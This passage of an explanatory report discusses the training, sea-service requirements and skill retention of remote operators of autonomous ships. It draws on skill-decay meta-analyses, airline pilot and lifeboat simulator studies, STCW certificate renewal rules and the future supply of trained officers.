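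Regulators argue that a MASS should be as safe as a conventional ship, and that training in remote operations adds to an officer's existing competence. In its framework, the MCA assumes that candidates already have the knowledge and experience behind their certificates, so a 40-hour course can be enough. Without that assumption, the course would also have to teach navigation, stability, weather and the collision regulations.

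Unions have an interest in a rule that reserves the new remote operator jobs for seafarers, but this does not make their argument for it wrong. Companies have mixed interests, because recruiting people without sea service would give them more candidates, but employing certified officers makes it easier to get a ship approved. Operators of uncrewed vessels helped develop the UK framework, which keeps the requirement for an existing certificate, though they may not have agreed with every rule.

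A certificate combines knowledge, a test and time at sea, and the evidence for each is different. CMOROC gives good reasons for the knowledge, and nobody disputes that operators need a test. Time at sea is harder to justify from the experiments. Navigators showed no advantage over gamers in the NTNU trial, but the trial did not test the slower judgements that sea service is supposed to teach. Experience is clearly not sufficient, since experienced people made mistakes in both the MUNIN and the Norwegian simulator trials, but it is still unclear whether it is necessary.

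A fair test would compare certified officers with people who had passed the same theory and simulator examinations but had never served at sea. Both groups would supervise ships for full watches and deal with heavy weather, damage, confusing radio calls and ships that broke the rules. Suppose 90% of the officers and 70% of the others handled the situations safely. To have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference, a study would need about 60 people in each group, whereas the NTNU trial had 32 in total.

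Keeping the rule permanently also poses a practical problem. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system bring skills from operating it by hand, which later generations will not have. If ships carry fewer officers, they will also have fewer places for trainees. A company that runs ships from shore could then depend on experience that only its competitors' crewed ships can provide.

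For now, it makes sense to require sea service of anyone in charge of a navigational watch on a large ship. Experienced officers are still available, and wrongly dropping the requirement could lead to deaths. The case is much weaker for a system administrator, who does not steer. Flag states could also use the experience-building phase to let a few people without sea service keep watch beside a certified officer. They could then publish how often the officer had to step in.

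## Keeping operators' skills

An operator who has learned to deal with handovers may not meet a real one for months. By then some of the training will have faded, and some skills fade faster than others. A single emergency can require manual skill to move a joystick, knowledge of a procedure to pass the ship to a backup ROC with the steps in the right order, and judgement to decide whether the automation's planned turn is safe.

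### How fast skills fade

The largest measurement of skill loss comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis that combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. The people studied had learned a task involving movement and took a test after a break. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

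*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of this analysis, estimates that after nine to 12 months without practice, a person of average accuracy would drop to what had been the 16th percentile at the end of training. The estimate is uncertain for long breaks because nearly half of the tests took place within a week of training. Many tests also averaged several attempts. Because people relearn quickly, the average hides how badly they did on the first attempt, which may be the only one an operator gets when facing a real collision.

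These figures apply best to steering, because the analysis covered only tasks that involve movement. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an older meta-analysis of 189 results, found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones. Most of the results came from laboratories. If the pattern holds in a ROC, an operator may still steer well after forgetting how to diagnose a problem.

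Instructors often recommend overlearning, which means continuing to practise in the same session after getting everything right. Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, asked 130 students to learn which countries ten cities were in, with either five or 20 rounds of practice. A week later, students who had 20 rounds remembered 70% and those who had five remembered 31%. After nine weeks the scores were 24% and 17%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The study tested memory for facts rather than ship handling, but it suggests that an extra hour of practice at the end of a course is less useful than an hour three months later.

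### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the automation off.

The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. With no autopilot or computer guidance, they strayed from an assigned course only once in 48 attempts during the arrival. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the route. Only one pilot completed this part without a significant error. Three descended below the permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

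The researchers also made instruments fail without triggering an alert. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

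Nobody had tested these pilots in the same way when they were newly trained, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how far each had faded. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides some of the missing evidence. Its pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their control skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft's position.

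Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Closely following what the automation does may therefore preserve navigation skills, but it may also be that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

Some of this may not apply to ships. Pilots usually take off by hand and often land by hand, whereas a remote operator might not steer for a year. An operator's controls may also respond with a delay, which pilots do not have to allow for. But an operator whose ship is in the open ocean often has time to look up a forgotten procedure. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed 74 studies from four kinds of transport and found only nine about ships, though the maritime results tended to fit the general pattern.

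### Evidence from ships and offshore platforms

The maritime study that comes closest to testing a rarely used emergency skill is about launching lifeboats. In *Simulator Training for Offshore Oil and Gas Emergency Preparedness*, Billard, Smith and colleagues (2018) taught 12 beginners to launch a lifeboat and tested them in a simulator every three months. At each session, participants repeated the launch until they could do all nine tasks.

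| Months after training | Participants who did every task at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 12 |
| 6 | 3 of 12 |
| 9 | 10 of 12 |

Everyone passed the initial course, but the three-month gap after it was too long. Most participants had mastered the drill by the third session, though it always took place in calm water. At month 12 they faced a night launch in three-metre waves with a fire on the platform, and their performance fell significantly. The study cannot show how much of this fall came from another three months without practice and how much from the new conditions. Billard works for Virtual Marine, which makes the simulator, but the poor results at three months do little to promote it.

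Other maritime studies also found that skills fade within a year. In an experiment by Jennifer Smith, one of Billard's colleagues, 36 people returned six to nine months after learning emergency escape routes in a virtual offshore installation. They had forgotten parts of both the routes and the procedures. An older study found that merchant marine cadets' watchkeeping skills had declined nine months after a simulator course. A refresher at six months reduced the loss in only some areas.

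Long service does not necessarily protect a skill that the job no longer uses. In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills*, Leclerc and Obeng visited 34 working seafarers who had all learned to use a sextant, the traditional instrument for finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. Only one could match all nine parts to their names, and years at sea did not predict the scores. All 34 declined to adjust the instrument by hand, though they may have been short of time or embarrassed rather than unable.

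Dynamic positioning operators do work similar to remote operation, as they watch a computer hold the ship in place and take over if it fails. In a Japanese simulator trial with nine operators, those with more ship-handling experience and earlier training responded differently to emergencies. Experience probably helps most with skills that operators still use in their work.

### Five ways to stay in practice

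The costs and risks in this table are judgements, because none of these studies compared the five methods.

| Method | What it preserves | Cost | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual control | Steering and a feel for the delay | Some of the operator's time on watch | A steering mistake on a real ship, and two more control transfers |
| Recurrent simulator sessions | Procedures and judgement in rare failures | Instructors, equipment and cover for the watch | Habits that suit the simulator but not the ship |
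| Unannounced drills | Readiness after a long quiet period | Disruption, and a second person to watch the real ships | Someone mistakes a real emergency for a drill |
| Rotation between sea and shore | Seamanship and knowledge of life on board | Months away from the ROC, and a place on a crewed ship | Remote skills fade in the meantime |
| Review of near misses | Judgement and knowledge of how systems fail | An hour or so for each case | People hide mistakes if they expect blame |

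Planned manual control can fail to exercise the skill that fades fastest. Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots keep their skills by moving the controls to follow a computer's instructions. A remote operator who steers along the software's suggested track gets similarly limited practice. It would be better to hide the suggested track for 20 minutes in open water and let the operator decide when to turn, with the automation ready to warn of danger.

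Simulator sessions are the only safe way to practise responding to a fire in the ROC or a turn towards another ship, but they need variety. Most of the lifeboat trainees mastered the calm-water drill but did worse in the night-time emergency with waves. Some ships carry simulators so that officers can practise between courses. Riviera Maritime Media's *Tidewater deploys DP simulators on offshore vessels* reports that Tidewater Marine uses them for dynamic positioning. One of its managers called the method "underused" and said that officers do not usually appreciate it, so the master has to lead the training. A ROC could put a simulator in the next room, but its senior staff would probably have to lead the training too.

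Rotation between ship and shore needs care in both directions. An operator who returns from four months at sea has recent experience of weather and crews, but has not handled a poor data link during those months. At the average rate of decline in the meta-analysis, the operator's accuracy would have fallen by about a third of a standard deviation. A simulator test before the first watch back would show whether the operator needs a refresher.

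Sharing near misses is the least expensive way to spread rare experience among operators. If each of a ROC's 20 operators handles three real handovers a year, they have 60 cases a year to share. The instructor could replay one up to the point of decision and ask everyone what they would do before showing the outcome. This exercises operators' judgement but doesn't teach them to steer.

### One handover every four months

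Suppose an operator handles a real handover every four months on average, and each takes five minutes. The ROC adds a two-hour simulator session each quarter, with four handovers and two silent errors that the operator has to notice unprompted. Each of these exercises also takes five minutes, and the rest of the session is for briefing and discussion. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Practice in an average year | Without simulator | With quarterly sessions |
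|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 3 | 19 |
| Takeovers after a silent error | 0 | 8 |
| Time spent handling situations | 15 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Longest gap between handovers | Sometimes over a year | About 3 months |

The sessions provide nine times as much practice and take eight hours a year, less than 0.5% of an operator's 1,700 working hours. They also limit the gaps between practice, which matter more than the average suggests. If real handovers come at random, an operator has an e⁻³ chance, or about 5%, of having none in a given year. In a ROC with 20 operators, about one would go a year without a handover, and the annual total of handovers would not identify that operator.

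At 0.08 standard deviations a month, accuracy would fall by 0.24 over three months and by 0.96 over a year. The monthly rate is an average for other tasks, so these figures give only a rough idea of the benefit of more frequent refreshers. The lifeboat results suggest that new operators need sessions closer together at first, perhaps after one, two and three months, and quarterly sessions only once they succeed at the first attempt. The training chapter of IMO's Code sets no interval for refreshers.

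### Does quiet monitoring count as sea service?

STCW requires officers to renew their certificates every five years. They usually qualify by showing 12 months of approved seagoing service in that time, or three months in the last six months. Under paragraph II/14.5.1 of the Code, a flag state may accept evidence of remote operational experience as equivalent for people who work in a ROC.

There is a good case for counting remote operation as sea service when operators renew their certificates. Otherwise, a remote operator who never goes back to sea could lose the certificate that the job requires, unless the flag state accepted another route such as a test or a course. Remote operators also use much of what the certificate covers in their daily work.

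But the Code does not specify how much remote work equals a month at sea, or what the operator must have done in it. An officer who keeps watch for eight hours a day works about 2,900 hours in 12 months. The operator in the example works nearly three times as many, 8,500 hours in five years, but handles real handovers for only an hour and a quarter. The operator could have spent the rest supervising attentively or being bored, and a timesheet would not show which. Quiet hours show that the operator was on duty and that nothing went badly wrong, but the automation may be the reason.

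Dynamic positioning has precedents for requiring more of operators than time served. The Nautical Institute's *Certification and Accreditation Standard, Vol.1* includes continuing professional development for operators who renew their certificates. Marine Link's *DNV GL Boost Role of DP Training Simulators* (2014) reports that DNV GL's recommended practice for initial training set learning goals instead of a universal number of days at sea.

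For a remote operator, the flag state could ask for a record of:

- the date and type of each handover, takeover and control transfer, marked as real or simulated
- how long the operator took to understand the situation and act
- interventions that turned out to be unnecessary, and silent errors the operator missed
- periods of manual control, with the weather and traffic
- the first attempt at an unfamiliar scenario, without a warm-up.

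The last item is the most informative because it is closest to what happens on a real watch. The others depend on chance, because an operator on a quiet route may have little to record. The MCA's pilot already gives candidates a record book for their in-service experience, and they could keep filling it in after they qualify.

Flag states also need to decide what the renewed certificate allows. After five years ashore, an operator may be competent in a ROC but out of practice at berthing a ship in a gale. The paragraph does not specify whether that person could return directly to working on a bridge. A flag state could limit the certificate to remote work until the holder has spent some time at sea under another officer.

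### Where experienced mariners will come from

Renewal keeps existing officers qualified but does not produce new ones. Suppose a company has 20 crewed ships, each with places for two cadets who need 12 months at sea. It can train 40 new officers a year. If it removes the crews from 15 ships, it can train only ten. If the remaining ships and the ROC need 120 officers who stay for ten years on average, the company has to replace 12 a year, two more than it can train.

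The company would not notice this at first, because officers from the 15 ships could work ashore. The shortage would appear as they retired, and a cadet takes years to become an experienced master. Few uncrewed ships are in service in 2026, so this is still a future problem, but the training places have to exist well before the company needs the officers.

Shorter sea time would allow more officers to be trained. Under DNV GL's practice for dynamic positioning, simulator training could replace up to half of the required time at sea. If the same were possible for watchkeeping, the company's ten cadet places could produce 20 officers a year. But the simulator would have to teach what cadets now learn on board, and dynamic positioning is a much narrower job than watchkeeping.

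Riviera Maritime Media's *Accreditation and training providers bemoan maritime skills shortages* reports that a manager at the simulator company Simwave had already heard from many clients that newcomers lacked knowledge of basic subjects such as the collision regulations. This evidence is second-hand, comes from a company that sells training, and concerns the quality of recruits rather than their number.

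The aviation research is also less reassuring for people who lack thorough early practice. The 747 pilots could still fly by hand because they had learned to do it very well, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less of this training. The same could be true of remote operators. Someone who has steered a real ship for only a few weeks has less skill to retain, and a quarterly session that refreshes an experienced master's skills may not be enough to build them in a newcomer.

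Companies that run ships from shore could pay for cadet places on other owners' ships, or keep cadet places on their own partly crewed ships. Flag states could make this a condition of approving a ROC that relies on certified officers. This would make remote operation more expensive but share the cost of training more fairly.
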